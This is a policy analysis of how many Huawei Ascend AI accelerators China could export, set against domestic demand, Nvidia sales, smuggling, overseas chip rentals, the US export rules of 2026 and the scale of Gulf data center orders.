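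A small export order would delay deliveries to Chinese customers only briefly. If Huawei delivers DeepSeek's 160,000 accelerators over a year, DeepSeek receives about 13,000 a month. Diverting 2,000 of those to a project like the one Huawei offered Egypt would delay DeepSeek's order by about five days. Diverting 20,000 would delay it by six or seven weeks, unless Huawei spread the shortfall among several customers. DeepSeek might accept that once, but a series of such orders would slow the training and sale of Chinese models.

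Huawei's phone business shows that it will put another goal ahead of AI customers at home. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, said on September 29 that China was short of advanced chip capacity and that Ascend needed it too, but that Huawei could still broadly meet its phone shipments, according to Huxiu. At the yields assumed earlier, the wafers for ten million phone chips could instead provide the dies for about 620,000 working Ascend 950s, though memory or packaging might prevent Huawei from finishing that many. Even so, phones probably displace far more accelerators than exports do. But phones earn money immediately, while the benefit of a foreign foothold is uncertain and may take years.

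Beijing has told companies to avoid Nvidia's chips in China even though Huawei can't supply enough replacements. It evidently accepts slower AI development now in return for a stronger domestic chip industry, and it could also accept some delay to gain influence abroad. But exports also compete with self-sufficiency, because an Ascend chip installed in Cairo instead of Inner Mongolia doesn't help a Chinese lab move its software away from Nvidia.

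China has exported scarce goods for diplomatic reasons before. In early 2021, Chinese companies sent tens of millions of Covid-19 vaccine doses abroad when fewer than one in twenty people in China had received one. China had very few infections at the time, so its people could wait fairly safely. Its AI companies are less able to wait for chips. The Chinese startup Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model by late November 2026, after the American restrictions on renting chips, according to AsiaOne.

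Idle computers inside China could make exports easier. Reuters reported in July 2025 that local governments had backed too many data centers, that many were running at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and that Beijing wanted a national network to sell the unused computing power. Operators could rent those machines to foreign customers, or use them to serve Chinese customers so that Huawei could export new Ascends. But the report predates the surge in demand that followed DeepSeek V4. Companies would hardly have paid a third more for a 950PR by September 2026 if idle machines could do the same work. Much of the capacity that was idle in 2025 was therefore probably too old, too scattered or too hard to program, or was already in use.

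## Western chips that Chinese firms buy, smuggle or rent abroad

Chinese companies buy Nvidia chips legally, smuggle them or use them in data centers abroad. In 2026 Nvidia probably delivered 90,000 to 120,000 H200s to China, and ByteDance alone planned to rent chips in Malaysia with the computing power of 82,000 H100s. In November Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments, and the US government began requiring licenses for large-scale renting. Chinese companies that lose Nvidia chips want more of Huawei's Ascends, which leaves fewer to export. But when Nvidia chips did free up Ascends, most of those probably went to other Chinese buyers.

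### Legal sales of the H20 and H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the October 2023 limits. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368 and it counts as 0.15 of an H100. But it can read 4 trillion bytes a second from memory, more than the H100 and as much as Huawei's 950DT, which makes it far better at running models than its TPP implies. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to deliver more than a million H20s that year, at $12,000 to $13,000 each. A million H20s have the arithmetic capacity of only 150,000 H100s, but their combined memory bandwidth is slightly higher than that of all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

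Washington stopped these sales in April 2025 by requiring a license. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, or about 370,000 chips at 2024 prices. The Trump administration agreed that summer to grant licenses in return for 15 percent of the revenue, but by then Beijing was discouraging purchases. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter ending in October 2025.

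Easing limits on the H200 was a much bigger concession, since it does nearly seven times as much arithmetic as the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for H200 exports to China with case-by-case review. Deliveries took months to start, and Kessler said in mid-July that they had begun in very limited numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026). By late August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to unnamed sources in ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), a repost of a Chinese technology site's story.

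Washington had approved up to 100,000 H200s for each Chinese company, but Beijing let them in under its own case-by-case import licenses. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. But the American licenses required the buyers to use the chips inside China, so much of the allowance may have been unusable.

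Sales then grew quickly. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended in October. That was about 2 percent of Nvidia's reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Nvidia planned to charge Chinese customers around $27,000 per H200. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips. The previous quarter's sales were below $890 million, which would buy at most 33,000 more. This gives the range of 90,000 to 120,000 chips for the year.

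Nvidia's $2.4 billion for the quarter is also close to the $3 billion that Huawei expected to average per quarter in 2026. So Eric Xu's claim in September that Ascend had passed Nvidia in China is less certain for that quarter than for the one before.

On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said the company would ship no more licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). The announcement that shipments have ended is stronger evidence than the forecast, which is weak by itself. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia had also forecast no Chinese data center revenue in August, and the company then sold $2.4 billion. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making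 major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The American approval still stands, so Nvidia could presumably resume sales if it and Beijing wanted to.

### Stockpiles and smuggled accelerators

Chinese companies have tried to buy ahead of each round of controls. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, Nvidia's version of the A100 for China, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. The October 2023 rule came before Nvidia could deliver most of the 2024 order. In early 2025, The Information reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in three months, more than three times what Nvidia sold them before the April license requirement.

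These purchases reduced the effect of the controls but did not eliminate it. Unlike stockpiled memory, which Huawei uses up as it builds new chips, an accelerator keeps working for years. But an A800 does only a third as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so the 2023 stock meets little of a large AI company's current needs.

Smuggling is much harder to measure. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a Center for a New American Security report, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 ban. It found systems with eight B200s, which are fast Blackwell-generation chips, selling for up to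 about $490,000. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 B200s, with the computing power of 37,000 H100s.

Criminal cases give some idea of the scale:

- In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million, which officials said might contain Nvidia chips.
- In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a guilty plea in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s that the defendants had exported or tried to export.
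- In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people over the diversion of servers to China. They alleged that an American server maker had sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a Southeast Asian company involved in the scheme during 2024 and 2025.

The New York case is still an allegation, and the Southeast Asian company may not have passed on everything it bought for $2.5 billion. But at around $300,000 for a server with eight H100-class chips, the purchases amount to about 67,000 chips. If even half of them reached China, the lowest estimates of smuggling are too low.

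Smuggled chips became much more expensive in 2026. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives a black-market price of $2.8 million for a B300 "rack". If "rack" means a system with eight processors, as it did in the Financial Times, each B300 costs about $350,000, nearly nine times what Epoch AI assumes a legal buyer pays. If it means one of Nvidia's large racks, which hold 72 processors, each costs about $39,000, roughly the legal price, which is hard to believe after a surge in prices. The higher price would show that Chinese buyers want far more smuggled chips than they can find, but not how many still get through.

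### Buying and renting abroad

A Chinese company can use Nvidia chips without bringing them into China. The simplest legal way was to rent them. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and repeated that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data center in Malaysia could therefore let a customer in Shanghai use an H100, even though an exporter needed a license to send the chip there.

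ByteDance's plan for Malaysia is the largest known example. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian cloud company, to deploy about 500 Nvidia Blackwell systems there, with hardware worth more than $2.5 billion. Aolani would own the machines and rent them to ByteDance. The systems contain about 36,000 B200s. Each B200 has a TPP of 36,000, or 2.3 H100-equivalents, so together they have the computing power of about 82,000 H100s. That is about eight times the computing power of the H200s ByteDance had received in China by August.

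Chinese firms have rented chips in other countries too. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that an Indonesian telecom company had bought 32 Nvidia racks with about 2,300 Blackwell chips for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai startup. The same month, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centers.

Nvidia's billing figures overstate how many of its chips go to Singapore. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, the company billed customers there for 18 percent of its revenue but shipped less than 2 percent of its products to the country. Many companies buy chips through Singapore and install them elsewhere. BIS also treats buyers in Thailand as unusually likely to divert chips.

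Chinese companies can also buy chips through subsidiaries abroad, and their budgets tend to combine these purchases with rentals. Tencent and Alibaba planned to spend 60 billion yuan or more on Nvidia hardware in 2027. At $40,000 each, that would buy about 220,000 B300s, which have the computing power of roughly 760,000 H100s. Servers and networking would take a large part of the money, but even half that computing power would be more than 40 percent of what Huawei will produce in 2026.

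#### Megaspeed

Renting and smuggling can be hard to tell apart, because a cloud company in Southeast Asia has a legitimate reason to import thousands of accelerators. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of passing Nvidia chips to China, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips and that the Commerce Department was investigating. Nvidia said at the time that its own inquiry had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips.

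Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of a much larger figure, $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. At the price for computing power implied by ByteDance's Malaysian plan, $12 billion would buy the equivalent of about 390,000 H100s. If a quarter of that went to China, it would provide about as much computing power as all the H200s Nvidia delivered in 2026. But the $12 billion covers deals, not confirmed deliveries, and officials have not said publicly what share of the chips they think reached China.

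Nvidia began to limit rentals to Chinese customers shortly before Washington did. Downing reports that Nvidia's cloud partners face a 51 percent non-Chinese quota, presumably the minimum share of their rented computing power that must go to non-Chinese customers. Under such a quota, a partner with 36,000 B200s could rent more than 17,000 of them to Chinese customers.

### The American measures of May and November 2026

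On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that exporters need a license to send advanced accelerators to subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, even in third countries. The October 2023 rule had already covered companies with a Chinese parent. But Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says it had been unclear which parts of BIS's earlier guidance still applied after the agency dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. The new guidance therefore probably did more to stop exporters from using that uncertainty as an excuse than to add a new restriction.

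A separate measure, the Affiliates Rule, would extend the restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses they own. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. The suspension does not affect the licensing requirement in the May guidance, because that requirement depends on where the parent company is headquartered.

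The guidance did not cover renting from a cloud company with no Chinese parent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed that on November 16 with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. The agency said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

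#### Data centers with Chinese customers

Exporters now need a license to supply accelerators to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, not where the data center is, although Johnson describes it as applying to data centers in the embargoed countries.

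"Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 / 54,000 ≈ 222 B300s

This threshold applies to the computing power provided to Chinese customers, so a large data center can rent them a small part of its capacity without a license. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule counts data centers that share resources as a single system, so operators can't get around the limit by dividing a customer's work among connected sites.

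A Chinese startup can still do serious work below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic performance. The same run would take about five months on 758 H800s. ByteDance's plan in Malaysia, however, totals 1.3 billion TPP, more than a hundred times the threshold.

The restriction also covers changes in use. If a data center imports chips for local customers and later rents a large number of them to a Chinese company, whoever makes the change needs a license. Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

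BIS will review applications case by case, so it has not banned renting outright. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. That could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose main products depend on them. The same accelerator can run a recommender system or train a language model, so BIS will have to rely on data center operators to find out what their customers are doing.

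#### Exports to five countries

BIS also requires a license to export advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. The exemption applies only to the country requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a license to rent more than 12 million TPP to ByteDance.

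BIS says it will consider import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the US export-control system for countries that tolerate evasion. It may also blacklist the companies and people involved or temporarily bar exports to them.

The rule remains in force as of early December. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could then revise the threshold or the exemptions. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of past renting are contestable. That dispute could matter for existing data centers, whose operators relied on a position BIS had held for more than a decade. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

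### How foreign chips free Ascends for export

An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, and Epoch AI's figures for 2026 give an average of 0.59 H100-equivalents per Ascend. So:

100,000 H200s / 0.59 ≈ 170,000 Ascends

The result depends on which Ascend chip is compared. A hundred thousand H200s do as much arithmetic as 127,000 910Cs or 198,000 950s. They have as much memory bandwidth as about 187,000 average Ascends, so the conclusion is similar for a company that mainly runs existing AI models.

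The next table applies the same conversion to the other channels. For smuggled chips, it assumes that each equals one H100.

| Channel | Period | Nvidia chips | H100-equivalents | Equivalent number of average 2026 Ascends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 sales | 2024 | 1 million | 150,000 | 250,000 |
| H20 sales | Quarter to April 2025 | 370,000 | 55,000 | 93,000 |
| H200 sales | 2026 | 90,000–120,000 | 90,000–120,000 | 150,000–200,000 |
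| Smuggling, median estimate | 2024 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 240,000 |
| ByteDance in Malaysia | Planned in 2026 | 36,000 | 82,000 | 140,000 |
| INF Tech in Indonesia | 2025 | 2,300 | 5,200 | 9,000 |

The last column shows the largest number of Ascends that each channel could free, not how many Huawei exports as a result. For that, two more shares are needed:

extra Ascends exported = equivalent number of Ascends × share replaced × share exported

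The share replaced is the fraction of the Nvidia computing power that the buyer would otherwise have got from Ascend chips. The share exported is the fraction of the freed Ascend chips that Huawei sends abroad instead of selling to another Chinese customer.

The share replaced is probably well below 100 percent. If smuggled B300s really cost $350,000 each, buyers are paying about $100,000 per H100-equivalent, roughly five times what the same computing power would cost in 910Cs at their September price. They would hardly do that if Ascends suited them just as well. Tencent's plan to move part of its 2027 Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers shows that some replacement does happen, though money meant for B300s would buy only 57 percent as much computing power even if spent on 910Cs. A company that lost H200s could replace a larger share for the same money, if Huawei had the chips, because H200s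 cost about $27,000 per H100-equivalent and B300s only about $12,000.

Huawei exports an even smaller share, because it gives priority to Chinese customers, who are already waiting for chips. If buyers replace half of the computing power and Huawei exports one in twenty of the freed Ascends, 100,000 H200s lead to about 4,200 extra Ascend exports. That is a small fraction of 170,000, but twice as many chips as Huawei reportedly offered Egypt.

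When Chinese companies lose access to Nvidia chips, they compete harder for Ascends, which gives Huawei more reason to sell them at home. The November rule could shift a lot of demand back to China, since ByteDance's Malaysian plan alone is equivalent to 140,000 Ascends. But Huawei exports so few accelerators that the rule can't reduce current exports by much. It is more likely to slow export growth in 2027 and later, when Huawei might otherwise have had more chips to spare.

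Beijing could also decide that the new restrictions make foreign customers more valuable, and export Ascend chips despite a worse shortage at home. The share of Ascend chips exported would then rise as the supply of Nvidia chips fell.

### Whether Nvidia's sales weaken Huawei

Defenders of Nvidia's sales to China expect them to hurt Huawei. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on CNBC in July 2025 that Washington wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Jensen Huang made a similar argument about developers when he warned against leaving the market to Huawei. On this view, each sale to ByteDance or Tencent deprives Huawei of money it could have spent on research and factories. It also keeps Chinese engineers writing software for Nvidia's chips, which makes Huawei's Ascend chips less attractive in China and abroad.

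In both this argument and the backfill argument, a Chinese company with an H200 needs fewer Ascends. The arguments differ on whether Huawei then sells fewer chips or sells them to other customers. If Huawei could make more accelerators than it could sell, losing a customer would reduce its output and revenue. But while it has more orders than chips, it sells the same number whether or not Nvidia competes, and an Ascend that ByteDance no longer needs can go to another buyer.

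Huawei is clearly in the second situation in 2026. Nvidia's H200 sales rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, and Huawei still raised its prices. Those prices might have risen more without the H200s, so Nvidia may have cost Huawei some profit, but there is no sign that H200 sales left Huawei with unsold chips.

Beijing's import licenses further weaken the argument that Nvidia's sales in China would hurt Huawei. Chinese officials can admit H200s when domestic companies are desperate for computing power and block them when Huawei needs customers. Even if Washington allows Nvidia to compete in China, it cannot make Beijing accept enough competition to damage Huawei.

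The argument about software is stronger. DeepSeek released V4, which it optimized for Ascends, a year after Washington cut off H20 sales and about three months before the first H200s arrived. That timing fits the idea that losing Nvidia's chips pushed Chinese developers toward Huawei, though Beijing was pushing them that way too. Better software for Ascends would also help Huawei abroad, because foreign buyers could run leading Chinese models with less work. A few months of H200 sales probably did little to reverse the shift toward Huawei, especially when companies could not count on the sales continuing.

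Competition from Nvidia could hurt Huawei more once Chinese factories catch up with demand, which Xu expects to happen in China somewhat later than 2029. Even then, Huawei might look abroad to replace customers it lost at home. Nvidia's sales in China would then reduce Huawei's revenue there but leave it with more accelerators to export.

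## How large a foreign order Huawei could fill

Huawei could fill an order the size of Malaysia's planned government project with about 2 percent of its 2026 output. Matching a mid-sized Gulf data center would take about 12 percent. The largest order under discussion, 500,000 Nvidia chips a year for the United Arab Emirates, would have more than twice the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei will make this year.

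### Speed, memory and price

The Huawei prices in this table are those Reuters reported for Chinese customers in September 2026. The H200 price is what Nvidia planned to charge in China, the B300 price is Epoch AI's assumption, and the H100 price is an analysts' estimate from 2023.

| Chip | Arithmetic speed (H100 = 1) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Price | Price per H100-equivalent | Bandwidth per $1,000 (GB/s) |
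| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 910C | 0.79 | 128 | 3.2 | $16,400 | $21,000 | 195 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.51 | 128 | 1.6 | $11,900 | $24,000 | 134 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.51 | 96 or 144 | 4.0 | $37,300 | $74,000 | 107 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 80 | 3.35 | $25,000–30,000 | $25,000–30,000 | 112–134 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 141 | 4.8 | $27,000 | $27,000 | 178 |
| Nvidia B300 | 3.4 | 288 | 8.0 | $40,000 | $12,000 | 200 |

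The B300 does 4.3 times as much arithmetic as the 910C, but only 1.8 times as much per dollar, because the 910C costs 41 percent as much. Its lead over the 950PR shrinks from 6.75 times per chip to about 2 times per dollar. Its lead over the 950DT was 3.4 times per dollar when Epoch AI assumed the 950DT cost $20,000, but at the September price it is 6.3 times, almost the same as the lead per chip.

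For a buyer who mainly wants to run existing models, the 910C is the best value of the three Ascends, with nearly the same bandwidth per dollar as the B300. Malaysia is considering the 910C rather than the newer 950, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report from September 2026. These comparisons leave out servers, networking, buildings and electricity, and a buyer who needs four times as many chips needs more of all of them.

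The 950PR's figures are less certain than the others. According to Tom's Hardware, the Atlas 350, an accelerator card that uses the 950PR, performs 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations a second. That is 22 percent fewer than Epoch AI assumes. If every 950PR ran at that speed, Huawei's 2026 output would be about 83,000 H100-equivalents lower. Reported prices also vary. In March, RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026) gave a range of 50,000 to 70,000 yuan, while Tom's Hardware cited a figure of 111,000 yuan.

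### Huawei's linked systems

A large model runs on many chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia joins 72 chips in one rack, where each can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, but only 100 gigabytes a second outside the rack. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, with optical cables between racks, and each chip can send 400 gigabytes a second even when all of them are sending at once.

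A CloudMatrix has the arithmetic speed of about 300 H100s, compared with 245 for a rack of 72 B300s. It also has more than twice the memory and twice the bandwidth. But it needs five times as many chips, which cost about $6.3 million at the September price, compared with $2.9 million for the B300s.

Huawei's hardware also needs far more power than Nvidia's to do the same work. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix draws about 560 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as a rack of Nvidia's GB200s, the generation before the GB300. Since it does only 1.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic, each operation takes about 2.3 times as much energy. The 950PR does no better against Nvidia's current chips. The Atlas 350, which uses the 950PR, draws 600 watts and performs 2.6 trillion 4-bit operations a second per watt. Nvidia's B300 draws 1,400 watts and performs 9.6 trillion per watt.

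The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, links 8,192 Ascend 950s and has the arithmetic speed of about 17 B300 racks. At that size, Huawei cannot give every chip a full-speed path to every other. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD, so data going from one end to the other crosses several shared links that may be congested. Huawei's advertised speed is how fast each chip can put data into the network, which is a poor guide to how fast the data arrives.

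This design suits mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks. Operators can spread the sub-networks over thousands of chips, and most messages between them are tiny. Epoch AI warns that larger systems need more switches and optical parts, which increase power use and failures.

Few foreign buyers would need a Huawei SuperPoD. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that Huawei planned to start renting out 1,024-chip Ascend 950 clusters outside China on November 30. Each cluster does arithmetic about as fast as two racks of Nvidia B300 chips.

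### CANN and CUDA

CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, the software developers use to program Nvidia's chips. Both turn a model's calculations into instructions for the chip and manage its memory and its communication with other chips. Software at this level and just above it can matter as much as the hardware. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another.

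Huawei's CANN software, which dates from 2018, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, which dates from 2007. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they never completed a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Training is harder than running a finished model because thousands of chips have to work in sync for weeks, and one fault can stop them all.

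Others have trained models on Ascends. Huawei's researchers reported in May 2025 that they had trained a language model with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 Ascends, achieving 30 percent of the chips' peak speed. Z.AI announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator entirely on Huawei hardware. But Huawei knows its own chips better than any customer, and training an image generator is a smaller job than the one DeepSeek attempted.

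Running models on Ascends has gone better. In April, TrendForce relayed a report that the 910C was the main hardware behind DeepSeek V4. DeepSeek plans to use its 160,000 Ascend 950DTs mainly for running models, which may mean it doesn't yet trust them for large training runs.

The 950 should be easier to program than the 910C. Older Ascend chips apply each instruction to a whole row of numbers, which uses silicon efficiently but is hard to program and incompatible with code written for Nvidia's chips. The 950 also supports Nvidia's method, in which a programmer writes instructions for a single thread and the chip runs many threads in parallel. Wccftech describes the new version of CANN as "CUDA-like" and says it has attracted Chinese customers.

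Malaysia would not get these improvements if it bought 910Cs. That matters little to a government that only wants to run DeepSeek's models, because Chinese engineers have already adapted them to Huawei's chips, but much more to a university or company whose engineers have written their own software for CUDA.

### Discounts and repairs

Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) reports "steep discounts" from Huawei but gives no figure. To match the B300's arithmetic per dollar, Huawei would have to cut its September prices by 43 percent for the 910C, 50 percent for the 950PR and 84 percent for the 950DT. To match the B300's bandwidth per dollar, it would need to cut the 910C's price by only about 2 percent.

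Huawei could easily afford a 43 percent discount on a small order. It would give up about $7,100 per 910C compared with selling to a Chinese customer. On 25,000 chips, that comes to $180 million, or 1.5 percent of the revenue it expects from AI chips this year. Malaysia may not need a large discount. The Next Web's *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports* says that the country's motive is control over its data, not price.

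Owners of Huawei's 910C could have trouble replacing failed chips, because Huawei may be unable to make many 910Cs after 2026, when its foreign memory runs out. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year, a data center with 25,000 would need 6,250 replacements over five years. A careful buyer would therefore ask for spares at the start, which would make the order a quarter larger. Newer Ascends could replace some failed chips, but they may not work in the same linked system. Reports of Huawei's foreign offers do not mention repair terms or spare parts.

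### The scale of the Gulf orders

Reuters reported in May 2025 that the United States had a preliminary agreement with the UAE to let it import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi, would get a fifth of them, and American companies would use the rest in data centers in the UAE.

The licenses that followed were much smaller. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, reports that in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. According to ServerNews, G42 expected in January 2026 to receive its first advanced chips within months, enough to start the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that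 this first phase was still expected to start in 2026.

Washington then removed the main legal obstacle. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that since July, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies operating in the UAE have no longer needed licenses for AI chips. The UAE could now import 500,000 chips a year if Nvidia had that many to sell it, but there is no public evidence of deliveries on that scale. The clearest example is a much smaller expansion by one Abu Dhabi company, described in CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026).

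Other countries in the region also have large plans. A U.S. deal with Qatar allows up to 300,000 chips through 2028, including 100,000 for QAI, the national AI company, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Humain said in November 2025 that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's partners plan to use more than 200,000 in Israel by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026).

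The next table converts the Gulf orders at 3.9 H100-equivalents per chip, the average for Nvidia's 2026 output in Epoch AI's estimates. The exception is G42's first license, which counts as 70,000 B300 processors because each GB300 module contains two.

| Order | Nvidia chips | H100-equivalents | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aleria, Abu Dhabi | 16,000 | 62,000 | 7% |
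| Humain's program with Nvidia | 27,000 | 105,000 | 12% |
| G42's first license | 70,000 | 240,000 | 27% |
| QAI, through 2028 | 100,000 | 390,000 | 44% |
| All of Qatar, through 2028 | 300,000 | 1.17 million | 133% |
| UAE, per year, as reported in 2025 | 500,000 | 1.95 million | 222% |
| Humain's long-term plan | 600,000 | 2.34 million | 266% |

Huawei would probably not have to replace all of these chips if Washington refused to sell them. American companies would operate two-thirds of Qatar's chips and four-fifths of the UAE's, and they would probably build elsewhere rather than install Ascends. Huawei's realistic customers are QAI and G42. G42's share of the reported UAE deal, 100,000 chips a year, still equals 44 percent of Huawei's output.

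### Orders of three sizes

Malaysia has budgeted 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) for its project. At $20,000 each, that would buy at most 25,000 Ascend chips, or 1.6 percent of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If all were 910Cs, they would have the computing power of about 20,000 H100s and fill 65 CloudMatrix systems, which would draw about 36 megawatts.

The real number is probably smaller, because the budget also has to cover servers, networking and software. If half the money went to chips, Malaysia could buy about 12,000. At 43 percent off the September price, however, the whole budget would buy 53,000 910Cs, or 12 percent of Huawei's 910C production for the year. Huawei could supply any of these quantities, but customers in China would have to wait longer.

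Humain's program with Nvidia is a good example of a mid-sized data center project. Hancock reports that it will use about 27,000 Nvidia chips and up to 84 megawatts, starting in late 2026, with large deployments from mid-2027. Matching its computing power would take about 180,000 Ascend chips of average performance, more than the 160,000 that DeepSeek may have to wait over a year for. Huawei could fill an order that large only by delaying a customer as important as DeepSeek.

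The buyer would also need a site with a larger power supply. About 133,000 910Cs would provide the same arithmetic speed, and in CloudMatrix systems they would draw about 194 megawatts, more than twice what Humain plans. Cheap electricity makes this less of a problem in the Gulf than elsewhere, but a site with an 84-megawatt connection could power fewer than half of the chips.

Huawei could not match the UAE's imports of 500,000 chips a year, even if it supplied none to Chinese companies. Matching one year's imports would take about 3.3 million average Ascend chips, more than twice as many as Huawei will make in 2026.

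### If Huawei exported 5, 10 or 25 percent

China has almost no surplus chips to export, so exports would leave fewer for domestic use unless China gets more foreign chips. The table shows how many H100-equivalents different export shares would provide. For 2028, it uses Epoch AI's forecast of about 1 million H100-equivalents made with Chinese HBM alone, and a higher case of 2 million. Huawei could reach 2 million by smuggling in as much HBM as it gets at home, or by making many more accelerators without HBM.

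| Share exported | 2026 | 2028, Chinese HBM only | 2028, higher case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 44,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 88,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 25% | 220,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |

With 5 percent of its 2026 output, Huawei could supply two projects the size of Malaysia's. With 10 percent, it could match Aleria's chips but not Humain's program. Even 25 percent would fall slightly short of G42's first license. At that rate, Huawei would need almost nine years to match one year of the reported UAE deal.

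Exporting 5 percent would send 75,000 Ascends abroad, which Beijing could justify for a few politically valuable customers. At 10 percent, Chinese companies would lose slightly more computing power than DeepSeek's whole order contains. The 90,000 to 120,000 H200s that Nvidia delivered to China this year would have made up for that loss, but those shipments have stopped. Exporting 25 percent would take 375,000 Ascends from Chinese customers, which Beijing seems unlikely to accept during a shortage.

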